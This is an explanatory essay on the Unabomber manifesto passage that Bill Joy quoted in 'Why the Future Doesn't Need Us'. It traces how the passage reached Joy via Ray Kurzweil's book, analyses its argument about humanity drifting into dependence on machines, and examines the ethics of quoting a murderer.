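# The Unabomber Quotation in Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

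## What did the Wired essay quote, and how did the passage get there?

Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in the April 2000 issue of Wired, an American technology magazine. Joy, a prominent computer scientist, argued that work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could end in human extinction and that scientists should give up the most dangerous parts of it. Near the start, he reprinted about 600 words on what might happen once machines can do everything better than people. He identified the author only below the passage, as Theodore Kaczynski, the serial bomber known as the Unabomber, who was by then serving a life sentence. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had taken it from a long essay that two newspapers published in 1995 after Kaczynski threatened to kill again if they refused.

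### Joy, Kurzweil and Kaczynski

In the spring of 2000 Joy was 45 and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had helped found in 1982. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had worked on the university's version of the Unix operating system and written vi, a text editor that programmers still use. At Sun he designed microprocessors and contributed to the Java programming language. Markoff (2000), in a news report on the essay, remarked that warnings about technology like Joy's had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Fortune had just published a generally optimistic cover article by Joy, "Digital Wonders", in its March 6 issue. Joy told Markoff that the Fortune article was about short-term issues in the computer industry, while the Wired essay dealt with long-term forces that would be harder to control.

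Kurzweil made his name with the first reading machine for the blind, then developed speech-recognition software and founded and sold several companies. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) went further, predicting that a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of a human brain and that by the 2030s people would be able to copy their minds into machines. *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 review in the Christian Science Monitor, advised readers to take the predictions very seriously because of Kurzweil's record.

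Kaczynski, a mathematician, was born in Chicago in 1942. He entered Harvard at 16, earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan and taught at Berkeley, but the academic community "was not a good fit", according to ABA Journal's *April 3, 1996: The Unabomber Is Apprehended*. He withdrew to Montana, where he lived near Lincoln in a ten-by-fourteen-foot cabin that he and his brother David had built.

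Between 1978 and 1995, Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and wounded 23 by the usual count; the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) gives 24 wounded. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, a Sacramento computer store owner; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, the president of a timber industry association. David Gelernter, a computer scientist and friend of Joy's, was among the wounded. The FBI code-named the case UNABOM after the early targets, universities and airlines.

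### How the manifesto came into print

For 17 years nobody knew who the bomber was. In June 1995 he offered to stop killing if The New York Times or The Washington Post printed the full text of his essay, "Industrial Society and Its Future", within three months, and three follow-up messages over the next three years. The essay, soon known as the manifesto, runs to about 35,000 words and calls for a revolution against the industrial and technological basis of modern society. The offer did not necessarily cover damage to property, according to *To End Killing, Unabomber's Text Printed*, a New York Times report carried by Spokane's Spokesman-Review.

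The publishers consulted each other and the government all summer. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh recommended publication, and the two papers agreed a few days before the deadline. The manifesto came out on September 19, 1995, as an eight-page section in all 850,000 copies of the Post, with the Times paying part of the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript* reported divided opinion that day. Arthur Sulzberger Jr., the publisher of the New York Times, reasoned that if the killing continued anyway, the papers would have lost only the price of the newsprint. Robert Blackmore, a retired professor of journalism, called the decision "giving in to blackmail", and a forensic psychologist who had followed the case expected it to have no effect on the bombings.

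The government wanted to prevent another death, but according to the FBI, its task force also hoped that a reader would recognize the author, and one did. Linda Patrik, who was married to David Kaczynski, suspected her brother-in-law. David did not believe it until he compared the manifesto with old letters. Time's *The Unabomber* (2013) recounts that he approached the FBI through a lawyer in January 1996. He handed over letters and other papers, and the bureau's analysts concluded that their author had almost certainly written the manifesto. Investigators used that analysis, along with facts about the bombings and Ted Kaczynski's life, to get a search warrant. Agents arrested Ted at his cabin on April 3, 1996, and found journals describing the crimes and a live bomb ready for mailing. He pleaded guilty in January 1998.

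The text that Kurzweil quoted was already public when Joy saw the passage, and its author had confessed in court. A newspaper had delivered it to hundreds of thousands of homes, and a small press had sold it in paperback from the following month. It had reached the public through a death threat, and Joy acknowledged in the first note to his essay that the newspapers had published "under duress". In the same note he agreed with some remarks by Gelernter, who had called it a tough decision for the papers and conceded that publication led to the suspect, but had written, "I would have told them not to publish."

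### From the manifesto to the magazine

Joy dates his alarm to a single conversation. In the autumn of 1998, he and Kurzweil spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (Dembski, 2021) places the conference at Lake Tahoe, where Dembski moderated a discussion of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Joy missed Kurzweil's talk and the panel that followed. Afterwards he was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and he and Searle resumed their argument from the panel. Kurzweil maintained that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, and hearing it from an inventor he respected unsettled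 him.

Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By Joy's account, reading it deepened his unease, and he was most troubled by a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge", which was the extract from the manifesto. (The Luddites were English workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the word is now an often hostile label for anyone who opposes modern technology.) In the finished book, readers have to turn the page to learn who wrote the extract, and during 1999 Joy began handing the book to friends and watching them find out.

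Kurzweil's recollections support the outline of this story. In *The 21st Century* (2001), a talk he had given the previous November, he recalled the bar at Lake Tahoe, with Searle present, and supposed that the conversation had "started Bill on a course that he's still on". Joy's article came out closer to a year and a half after they met, but in a panel discussion printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil put the gap at about eight months. That would date the article to the middle of 1999, and it cites a newspaper column of November 19, 1999.

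Joy's reading and conversations during that time also influenced the essay. He read *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to succeed human beings. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy had stopped worrying about nanotechnology years before, after physicists persuaded him that it might never work, but Hasslacher's news made him worry again. The issue of Wired with the essay went on sale on March 13, 2000.

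### What the essay argues, and where the passage stands

Joy's warning concerns genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, or GNR. To build the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, a government generally needed rare materials, protected information or large facilities. Joy thinks GNR will require only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could cause destruction on a scale that only states could manage before. Self-replication multiplies the danger: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". From genetics, he fears an engineered plague that kills selectively. From nanotechnology, he fears "gray goo", the field's name for tiny machines that copy themselves until they have destroyed the living world. He expects that by 2030 computers may be powerful enough for an intelligent robot, and that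 it is a small step from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves and replace us. Companies are doing most of this work for profit, and he sees no one with a plan for stopping it.

Joy considers two other ways to avoid the danger and rejects both. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the emigrants. Defensive shields, such as the immune system of tiny machines that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, could attack what they were meant to protect. The only realistic choice left, he concludes, is *relinquishment*, in which people would limit the most dangerous technologies by agreeing not to pursue some of the knowledge behind them. He does not list the research that should stop. His model is the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties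 of 1972 and 1993 that banned biological and chemical weapons. He admits that GNR will be harder to police, because the same work has commercial and military uses. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

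The quoted passage begins about 400 words into the essay, directly after the scene in the bar, and fills three paragraphs. Markoff described the essay as 20,000 words long, but the online text is roughly 12,000 words with its notes. The passage makes up about a twentieth of that text and less than a fiftieth of the manifesto. It discusses whether people or machines would be in control once machines do all the work. It does not discuss relinquishment or self-replication, on which Joy's own case mostly rests. The main text does not name Kaczynski after roughly the first 2,000 words. Cutting the passage would have removed the essay's most memorable page but barely changed the argument for relinquishment.

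That page led to three disputes, which people often confuse. The first is whether Kaczynski's reasoning about machines is correct. That depends on the steps of the argument and on how people really come to rely on their tools, and his crimes are not evidence either way. The second is the moral question of whether Kurzweil and Joy should have printed the passage. Here the crimes matter a great deal, because Kaczynski had killed to get readers and some of the people he maimed were still alive. The third is the historical question of whether the association with a terrorist made later calls for restraint, including in AI, easier to dismiss. A reader can think that the passage is sound but that using it was indecent, or that Joy had every right to quote it but lost support by doing so.

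## What does the quoted passage argue, and does the argument hold?

In the quoted passage, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines better than people at everything, and asks who would then be in charge. If the machines make the decisions, he expects people to become so dependent on them that they cannot stop using them. If people keep control, he expects a tiny elite to have it and everyone else to live at the elite's mercy. His argument about the first case holds up fairly well if people ignore how much harder it is becoming to go back and have no good way to check the machines. His argument about the elite is weaker because he leaves out law, voting and rivalry among the powerful, and relies on a theory of human needs that he explains only elsewhere in the manifesto.

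### The argument step by step

The reasoning of Kaczynski, in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, comes to twelve steps:

1. Computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people.
2. Large, organized systems of machines then do all the work, and nobody needs to work any more.
3. Either people let the machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control of the machines.

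If the machines decide:

4. People let machines take over one decision after another, because the machines decide better.
5. Society grows more complicated, until people are no longer able to make the decisions that keep it running.
6. By then people cannot switch the machines off, because they could not survive without them.
7. The machines are therefore in effective control, and nobody can guess what they will do.

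If people keep control:

8. Ordinary people may control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems.
9. The elite has better techniques for controlling the masses and no longer needs their labor.
10. The elite may kill the masses, bring down their birth rate until they die out, or look after them.
11. If it looks after them, their lives will be so empty that someone will have to re-engineer them to bear it.
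12. They may be happy, but they will be no freer than domestic animals.

Kaczynski draws no overall conclusion in these paragraphs, but the obvious one is that if step 1 happens, most people lose control of their lives whichever way step 3 goes. He claims that everyone else would have no defense if the machines were hostile or the elite cruel, but he does not predict that they would be. Pointing out that machines have no wish to rebel therefore does not answer his argument.

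Kaczynski supposes step 1 without giving reasons to believe it. Doubts about whether the machines it describes are possible bear on whether the argument matters, but they don't show a flaw in its reasoning.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Economists point out that someone who is worse at every task can still find work at the tasks where the gap is smallest, as long as the better worker's time is scarce. But that work might not pay enough to live on. Joy follows the passage with an extract from Moravec's *Robot*, in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space until people cannot afford the necessities of life. They would then be about as badly off as people with no work.

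Step 3 leaves out the mixed cases, in which people oversee some decisions and not others. One of its two cases can also turn into the other, because an elite in charge of huge systems of machines would have the same reasons as anyone else to let the machines decide, and might gradually come to depend on them.

### Why sensible steps can add up to a bad result

Kaczynski expects readers to object that nobody would be foolish enough to hand all power to machines. He replies that machines could gain that power without people deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. People would let machines make one decision after another because they found that the machines decided better than they did, and the harm would come from these choices added together.

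Earlier in the manifesto, Kaczynski makes the same argument about technology in general. When cars first appeared, nobody had to buy one, and people who walked lost nothing. Then cities changed to suit cars, until most people lived too far from work and shops to walk, so cars were no longer optional for people born later. He also compares freedom to a weak landowner whose stronger neighbor repeatedly demands land and settles for half of what he asked, until the neighbor owns it all. The car example fits the drift argument better, because the landowner knows he loses something in every bargain, whereas someone who delegates to a machine gains each time. Joy warns of the same pattern when he writes that "small, individually sensible advances" can add up to great danger.

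If each handover of decisions to machines left people better off, after counting all its harms, the whole series would leave them better off too. For the series to end badly, people must overlook some harm each time. Kaczynski does not name this harm, but his remark that turning the machines off would amount to suicide suggests that each handover does harm by making it harder to go back.

Suppose, for example, that a town hands ten tasks in running its water supply to an automated system, one task a year, and each handover saves $4 million in total. Going back to human operators would cost $1 million times the square of the number of handovers, so $1 million after one, $4 million after two, and $9 million after three. The cost climbs because the old operators retire, nobody trains new ones, and engineers rebuild the pumps to suit the machines. Suppose also that, once the handovers stop, there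 is an even chance that the town will have to go back, perhaps because the system starts making choices that residents cannot accept.

| Tasks handed over | Total saving | Cost of going back | Saving minus half the cost of going back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $4 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $16 million | $8 million |
| 7 | $28 million | $49 million | $3.5 million |
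| 10 | $40 million | $100 million | −$10 million |

If the council looks only at the savings, it approves all ten handovers. If it also counted the likely cost of going back, it would stop after four, because the fifth saves $4 million but adds $9 million to that cost, half of which is $4.5 million. After ten, the town is on average $10 million worse off than if it had never started, although every vote seemed to save money. If the cost of going back rises beyond what the town could pay, the town reaches the point Kaczynski describes, where switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

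Councils could easily overlook this risk, since it falls on their successors and may never materialize. Competition gives them another reason to go on. Kaczynski leaves it out of the passage, but in a later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), he argues that groups that limit their use of technology lose out to groups that do not, as the philosopher Ole Martin Moen explains in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). This strengthens the drift argument, because even a town that saw the danger might be unable to stop without losing out to others.

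But going back does not have to get harder this quickly. The town could keep a trained crew, run the pumps by hand for a week every year, and refuse any system it could not replace piece by piece. These precautions would use up some of the savings, and Kaczynski thinks they never last. He argues that reformers relax after a victory while scientists keep working, and that every law or custom eventually breaks down, whereas an invention stays. His main evidence is that environmental laws had looked secure and were starting to break down as he wrote, which is weak support for a claim about all laws and institutions. The United States did give up biological weapons, the case Joy takes as his model, but it had never relied on them for food or electricity, so that case does not show that people can give up something they depend on.

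### Is dependence the same as loss of control?

Kevin Kilty objects that people already depend on many things that do not rule them. In *Bill Joy's Fears* (2000), a reply he posted on his own website, he lists what he takes to be the essay's premises and answers them one at a time. On the drift into dependence, he answers that "It's too late to worry about this." He argues that the Earth could not support its present population without technology, and that people have relied on crops and animals for thousands of years. Kilty had to write his reply with Microsoft's software and put it in a format that a web browser could read. He had no say in any of this and did not find it much of a burden.

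He is right that people can live with dependence. But he restates the premise as dependence on machines in general and drops the part about decisions. People who depend on a system that makes decisions are in a worse position than people who depend on crops, because the decisions may go against them and they still cannot leave.

Kaczynski's own reasoning has a gap in the same place. People who cannot make a decision themselves may still be able to set its aims or judge its results. A patient who cannot perform an operation can still refuse it or find another surgeon. Kaczynski argues that because people could not make the decisions, they would have to accept all of them. This assumes that people could neither check the machines' work nor choose between rival machines. The assumption may be true of machines far more intelligent than people, but he does not argue for it.

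### The elite and the people it no longer needs

In the second half of the passage, Kaczynski treats the elite as a single group with one attitude toward the masses. It is ruthless and kills them, humane and lets them die out, or made up of "soft-hearted liberals" who look after them. He is more careful eleven paragraphs earlier in the manifesto, where he allows that the system may be fragmented, with large organizations that cooperate in some ways and compete in others, as governments and corporations do today. He adds that even the few people with real power would have little freedom, because the system would regulate their behavior too.

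Rivalry within the elite would change the argument, though not always in the masses' favor. A faction that wanted supporters might protect ordinary people. But rival factions might also put every resource into outdoing each other, and feeding people who produce nothing would then take resources away from that competition.

The quoted passage does not consider law or democracy. Kilty objects that politicians will make sure they belong to any such elite, and that they increasingly get their power from voters. He expects there will always be someone like Al Gore, then the Democratic presidential candidate, promising to fight for the voters. Joy also reprints an extract from Moravec, who thinks governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

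These are real omissions, and steps 8 to 10 fail without some reason why voters would not stop the elite. Kaczynski could answer with his general view that no law lasts, but step 9 gives him a better answer. Governments have needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight, and a general strike or a mutiny can bring down a government. If machines did all the work and all the fighting, people could still vote, but they would have much less power to enforce the result. Anyone who relies on democracy here has to explain why the powerful would keep obeying election results once they could manage without the voters, and Kilty does not try to.

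Kilty also replies that the economy seems to need "every warm body", citing the difficulty American employers were having in finding workers in 2000. That is a fair reason to doubt that machines were about to make people superfluous, but it does not address the argument, which is about what would happen after machines could do every job better. He also jokes that perhaps "some guy living in a Montana cabin" dreamt up the premise, which is not evidence against it.

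Most of Kilty's remaining answers concern Joy's own premises. He finds no argument in the essay that intelligent robots will exist by 2030, or that a robot species is only a "small step" from there, and he ends his reply by imagining a 2030 robot that logs an error message and shuts down. He accepts that caution is reasonable, but he is more afraid of excessive worry about a future that nobody can extrapolate with confidence.

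### The theory behind "purposeless"

Step 11 depends on what Kaczynski calls the power process. The quoted passage doesn't explain the phrase, so readers of Kurzweil's book or of Wired had to guess what it meant. In the manifesto, Kaczynski defines it as a human need, probably biological, to have goals, make an effort and reach at least some of them. He says most people also need autonomy, which means doing this under their own direction. He asks readers to imagine a man who can have anything by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first, but he grows bored and may become clinically depressed. As historical evidence, Kaczynski says that leisured aristocracies tend to become decadent, while those that have to fight to keep their power do not.

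Sean Fleming, a politics researcher at the University of Nottingham, traced the sources of these ideas in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), using Kaczynski's prison letters and copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from his cabin. He found that Kaczynski derived the power process from popular science, chiefly from the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski also drew on them for "surrogate activity", his term for hobbies, sports, research and other pursuits that people take up when survival no longer demands much effort. He thought these substitutes were not enough for most people, and he blamed the shortage of real goals for much modern depression and anxiety.

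People plausibly need goals and effort, but it is much less clear that the goals have to be matters of survival. People still play chess and train for tournaments, although computers play better, and many retired people are content. Kaczynski could call all of this surrogate activity and insist that it does not truly satisfy anyone. But if he gives that answer whenever someone seems satisfied, no observation could count against his claim. He most needs evidence at step 11, which begins with the words "Of course".

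Step 12 raises a question of value, because Kaczynski grants that the engineered people may be happy but still regards their condition as a disaster. He must therefore rank freedom above happiness. Many readers would agree, at least in so extreme a case. But he does not argue for this ranking, and Moen finds that he never states what he considers ultimately good. Moen suggests several candidates, including naturalness, struggle, freedom and fulfillment, but cannot settle on one from the texts.

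### What Kaczynski wrote around the passage

The three paragraphs are numbers 172 to 174 of the manifesto. Kurzweil's version differs only in minor details from the text that The Washington Post (1995) printed. For example, the newspaper has people handing over "all power" to the machines, while Kurzweil and Joy both have "all the power".

In the paragraph just before the quoted passage, Kaczynski supposes that industrial society survives the next several decades and gets its "bugs" worked out. He thought it might break down instead, and expected the matter to be settled within 40 to 100 years. The passage opens with the word "First" because intelligent machines are the first of several possibilities he then considers. The excerpt ends before he reaches the next one.

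In paragraph 175 of the manifesto, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists fail to create artificial intelligence. Machines still take over the simpler jobs, more and more people of lower ability cannot find work, and those with jobs have to be better trained and more docile. In paragraph 176, he imagines machines doing the important work while people shine each other's shoes and drive each other around in taxis, which he calls a "contemptible" end for the human race. He expects a bad result with or without intelligent machines, so the manifesto's case against technology does not depend on the passage that made it famous among computer scientists.

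He also admits in paragraphs 176 and 177 that his scenarios can mix and do not exhaust the possibilities, though he can think of no plausible alternative that is any better. In Moen's summary, Kaczynski holds that a society that keeps its technology faces either eradication or a comfortable captivity like the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Moen objects that Kaczynski gives no argument for this, and that it fits badly with his claim in the 2016 book that no society can predict its own behavior for long. Moen's summary slightly oversimplifies the passage, where Kaczynski declines to guess what machines in control would do. But the objection is sound, because being unable to think of a better future is a weak reason to believe that none is possible.

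Two paragraphs later he concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". In the next part of the manifesto, "Strategy", he wants revolutionaries to increase the stresses in industrial society until it is weak enough to overthrow, and then to make sure that nobody can rebuild it: "The factories should be destroyed, technical books burned, etc." He acknowledges that many people will die if the collapse is sudden, but answers that many value freedom and dignity more than a long life.

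None of this is in the excerpt. Fleming once divided the whole manifesto into five claims, which UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes:

- Modern technology is a single system that perpetuates itself outside human control.
- People are biologically and psychologically unsuited to living in it.
- Its continued growth will end in humanity's destruction or complete subordination.
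- Reform is impossible, so only a revolution can prevent this.
- Left-wing activism is a false rebellion that distracts people from the real problem.

The quoted passage illustrates the third claim and touches on the first two. A reader could accept every word of it and still have no reason to accept the fourth. To support that claim, Kaczynski has to show that no reform could work and that the collapse of industry would be worth the deaths. The history of his ideas suggests that the step from the passage to the fourth claim is large. Fleming found that Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist of the left who argued that the pursuit of efficient methods had come to dominate modern life. The two had corresponded, but Ellul "never became an anti-technology radical", as Stephen Hayward notes in an article excerpted in Mosaic's *The Unabomber,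 Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023).

Moen thinks that Kaczynski also relies on a hidden double standard to reach his conclusion. Kaczynski concedes that disease left primitive people helpless, but writes that they could accept the risk stoically. His only reason for not expecting the same of modern people is that disease is nobody's fault, whereas the problems that technology causes are "imposed". Moen answers that blame is irrelevant when comparing how well people live. Kaczynski also concedes that anyone may legally live in the wild, as he did, but gives modern society no credit for it, because an opportunity that society grants still leaves people "on a leash". He gives little weight to the benefits of industry, although average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. By these standards, people have almost nothing to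 lose by destroying industrial society. Moen rejects both the standards and the conclusion, but he shares Kaczynski's worries that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do and that competition pushes people to use it before anyone can regulate it. He sees these as reasons to support more research on threats to humanity's survival, stronger institutions and closer international cooperation.

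Joy's relinquishment is the kind of reform that Kaczynski expects to fail. Kaczynski argues in the manifesto that revolutionaries could overthrow the entire technological system more easily than reformers could put lasting limits on one part of it. His example is genetic engineering, one of the three fields that Joy wants to restrain. He also dismisses codes of medical ethics because he thinks people would never keep to one strict enough to protect freedom, while Joy proposes an ethical code for scientists. Someone who read only the excerpt would not know that Kaczynski had already rejected Joy's main proposals.

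Kurzweil gave the excerpt its heading, "The New Luddite Challenge", in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kaczynski had called this part of the manifesto "The Future". Straight after Kaczynski's name, Kurzweil tells the story of the Nottingham weavers, who lost their livelihoods when economic power passed to the owners of the new textile machines. The comparison fits the half of the passage about an elite that owns the machines, but not the drift argument, in which nobody resists the machines and people welcome each one for good reasons. Joy reprinted the heading with the passage, and Kilty mistook "New Luddite" for Joy's description of his own concerns, although Joy writes in the essay, "I am not a Luddite."

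## Why did Ray Kurzweil put the passage in his book?

Kurzweil said he included the passage because he agreed with much of what Kaczynski wrote about the dangers of technology, wanted to answer complaints that his earlier work had neglected those dangers, and thought a violent reaction against machines was a strong possibility. He had "Molly", an imaginary reader who questions him between chapters, object to his using a murderer's words, and he largely conceded the point. Reviewers attacked the book on many grounds in 1999, but the quotation does not seem to have bothered them.

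### The use an optimist had for it

The passage comes near the end of chapter 8 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, just before the chapters that forecast the next century. Kurzweil had already faced the Luddites' complaint in his own business. When advertising agencies began using his synthesizers instead of live musicians, the musicians' union objected. He replied that the machines were good for musicians, because the makers of low-budget industrial films could now use original music rather than old recordings. He admits that this did not persuade the union, since synthesizer players tended not to be members.

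Kurzweil's general answer to the Luddites is that automation creates more and better jobs than it destroys. In 1870 about 12 million Americans had jobs, a third of the civilian population. By 1998, 126 million did, or two thirds. But the new jobs appear at the top of what he calls the skill ladder, and he thinks the ladder will one day extend beyond the ability of any human being, however well educated. In his view, people will then be able to keep pace only by merging with their machines.

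Kurzweil accepts the premise of Kaczynski's passage, but he expects a third outcome, in which people and machines merge, rather than control by the machines or by an elite. The passage sets up the problem that this merger is supposed to solve.

His forecasts suggest that the merger would not be entirely voluntary. He expects that by 2099, people without neural implants will be unable to converse meaningfully with people who have them. They could refuse an implant only in the way that people in Kaczynski's example can refuse a car after cities have changed to suit drivers. Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 also includes an underclass left behind by rising skill requirements and "politically neutralized" by public assistance and general affluence. Its situation is uncomfortably close to that of the people in the passage whom a kindly elite looks after but no longer needs.

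Kurzweil gave another reason in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*. He recalled that he decided to focus on the dangers of technology in this book because critics had faulted his first for paying them too little attention. This explains why he wanted a dark scenario, though not why he took it from Kaczynski. His account also exaggerates how dark the book is. In *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a debate with the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney published in the Ottawa Citizen, the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer admired the book but found it "too Pollyannish". His main complaint was that Kurzweil expected intelligent people and intelligent machines to live side by side without conflict.

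### The argument with Molly

Kurzweil wrote both parts of the dialogue, so he had thought of Molly's objections himself and decided to print them. Publishers Weekly found the device awkward in its review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but at the end of chapter 8 the dialogue lets him admit things he leaves out of the main text.

Molly starts with the drift argument. Kurzweil has pointed out that hardly anyone would have noticed if all the computers had stopped in 1960, whereas in 1999 it would be serious. She asks whether people are therefore already in the position Kaczynski describes. Kurzweil answers that people are already that dependent on machines, but the machines are not yet as intelligent as the ones Kaczynski describes.

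Molly then remarks that the quotation was surprisingly coherent. Kurzweil says the whole manifesto is rather well written and quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who called its language "clear, precise and calm". He adds that Kaczynski has attracted quite a following among anarchists and opponents of technology on the internet, and she points out the irony.

When she asks why he quoted Kaczynski, he says the manifesto is as persuasive as any other account of the harm done by the technological age. She tells him he has missed her point. The Luddites are probably not happy to have Kaczynski as a symbol of their ideas, and by making him their spokesman Kurzweil is "sort of discrediting their movement". "Okay, that's a legitimate objection," he replies. He supposes he could defend the long quotation as an example of violent Luddism, because the movement began with violence and machines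 pose such a basic challenge to the human race that violence may well return in the coming century.

This is a poor defense, because nobody in the passage attacks machines or the people who build them. The only violence in it is what a ruthless elite might do to everyone else. To illustrate violent Luddism, Kurzweil could have quoted Kaczynski's plans for revolution or described the bombings. His forecast for 2009, a few pages later, includes a growing neo-Luddite movement, but prosperity limits its influence, and it succeeds in making continuing education a right for employees. Molly also doubts the defense, saying he seemed to be using the quotation as more than an example of something on the fringe. Kurzweil then drops the defense and admits, "I was surprised how much of Kaczynski's manifesto I agreed with."

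As an example, Kurzweil quotes a different paragraph of the manifesto, in which Kaczynski argues that people cannot keep the good parts of technology without the bad. Kaczynski says that progress in medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich, technologically advanced society can supply. Kurzweil agrees up to this point, writing "So far, so good."

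He concedes too much. The example shows that medicine needs a broad base of science and industry, but not that it needs everything else people can build on that base. The United States gave up biological weapons without giving up modern medicine. The concession would also rule out Joy's relinquishment, which depends on being able to give up the most dangerous technologies and keep the rest.

Kurzweil disagrees with Kaczynski's view that the bad parts of technology outweigh the good, but he does not think the view is crazy, and he allows that humanity may come to regret its technological path. He believes that the potential gains are worth the risk, but adds that this is a belief and "not a position I can easily demonstrate". Asked about the gains, he mentions wealth, health and longer lives, then says that these are not his primary point. He cares most about the chance to expand the mind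 and create knowledge, which he regards as a spiritual quest. When Molly asks whether we are to risk the survival of the human race for this quest, he answers, "Yeah, basically," though he reminds her that society is going down this path for the material gains.

Three years later he put the material gains first. In remarks printed in Partisan Review (2002), he pointed out that two centuries earlier nearly everyone had been desperately poor and the average life span was 37 years. Billions of people still lived in poverty or suffered from diseases that technology could soon overcome, so he saw a moral imperative to keep developing it. This is a better argument than the one he gave Molly, because it doesn't require anyone to share his spiritual ambitions. He still regarded the dangers as grave. When a Nobel Prize-winning biologist told him that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years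 away, he replied that progress was speeding up so fast that it would take about 25 years.

At the end of the dialogue, Kurzweil says that people should not see the advance of technology as an impersonal, inexorable force, and Molly reminds him that he has called it inexorable himself. He then makes the weaker claim that people cannot stop technology but can shape it and "channel its direction". This may be compatible with his earlier concession if he means adding safeguards instead of giving up whole fields. He says only that he has tried to shape technology in his own work, and Molly observes that there seem to be a lot of slippery slopes ahead.

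### Does terrorism work?

Midway through the conversation, Molly returns to her objection and reminds Kurzweil that Kaczynski is a confessed murderer. He says that he is glad Kaczynski is in prison, but that terrorism is unfortunately effective, which is why it survives. Molly thinks instead that terrorism undermines the positions it publicizes, because people come to see the terrorist's ideas as crazy or at least misguided.

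Kurzweil replies that this is only one of the reactions people have. He borrows the term "society of mind" from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a collection of simple agents. He says one part of a person's mind reasons that because the actions were evil and crazy, the ideas must be too. Another part reasons that someone who goes to such extremes must feel very strongly, so his ideas may have some merit, and a more moderate version of them may be legitimate.

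Both inferences are bad, because a murderer can be right about machines and the strength of his feelings is no evidence that he is. But Kurzweil is describing how people react, and he could be right that many people have both reactions. Molly compares the second reaction to Hitler's "big lie", the idea that people will believe an enormous falsehood because they can't imagine anyone daring to invent it. Kurzweil sees a similarity but answers that Hitler's views were as extreme as his tactics, whereas many of Kaczynski's arguments are reasonable even though he "does end up in an extreme place".

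They are also talking about different kinds of success. Kaczynski's bombs certainly won him readers, including Kurzweil, who agreed with much of the diagnosis but rejected the revolution that Kaczynski was killing for. Molly is more concerned with peaceful critics of technology, who might be harmed by an association they did nothing to earn. *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, a 1996 essay in the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate, gives a small example. Co-workers teased its author, who was openly a Luddite, about being the Unabomber. The essay describes this as a common experience, at a time when the FBI's hotline was receiving at least 20,000 tips. But it also reports a muted, comic sympathy for the bomber, so both reactions existed in 1996. Later experiments on extremists and public opinion give a better idea of which is stronger.

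### Other respectful readers

Kurzweil was far from the first to take the manifesto seriously. Wilson, the political scientist he quotes, had studied it carefully after learning that it mentioned him by name. But Wilson was writing about Kaczynski's sanity. In January 1998, while a psychiatrist was examining Kaczynski for the court, Wilson argued in *Kaczynski's Actions Prove He Is Not Insane* that Kaczynski was almost certainly fit to stand trial. He compared the manifesto to the work of a very good graduate student. He added that if its author was mad, then Rousseau, Paine and Marx were "scarcely more sane" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*).

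Wilson's praise applied only if the reader granted Kaczynski's starting assumption and found his call for revolution tolerable. Kurzweil leaves out this condition. He uses the quotation fairly enough, to correct the popular picture of Kaczynski as a madman, but a reader could easily think Wilson found the argument convincing.

Kirkpatrick Sale was closer to Kaczynski's views. He had just published a history of the Luddites, and the FBI asked him to review the manuscript before the newspapers printed it. His article reached newsstands in The Nation just as the manifesto came out. In the part that the magazine reprinted as *April 3, 1996* (2015), Sale agrees that reform is not enough to change a society's direction for good, and says he "might even agree" that revolution is necessary in certain circumstances. But he cannot work out what kind of revolution Kaczynski wants. Kaczynski insists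 that it need not be violent, yet he takes the French and Russian revolutions as models and wants the remains of the system smashed. The reprint opens with a shortened quotation in which Sale simply agrees that revolution is necessary, which makes him sound more extreme than he was.

The day after Kaczynski's manifesto was published, the Los Angeles Times' *Heed the Message, Not the Messenger* (1995) reasoned much like the second contingent in Kurzweil's imaginary head. It called Kaczynski's language wooden and his logic murky, but urged readers to think about the conditions that could drive someone to such hatred.

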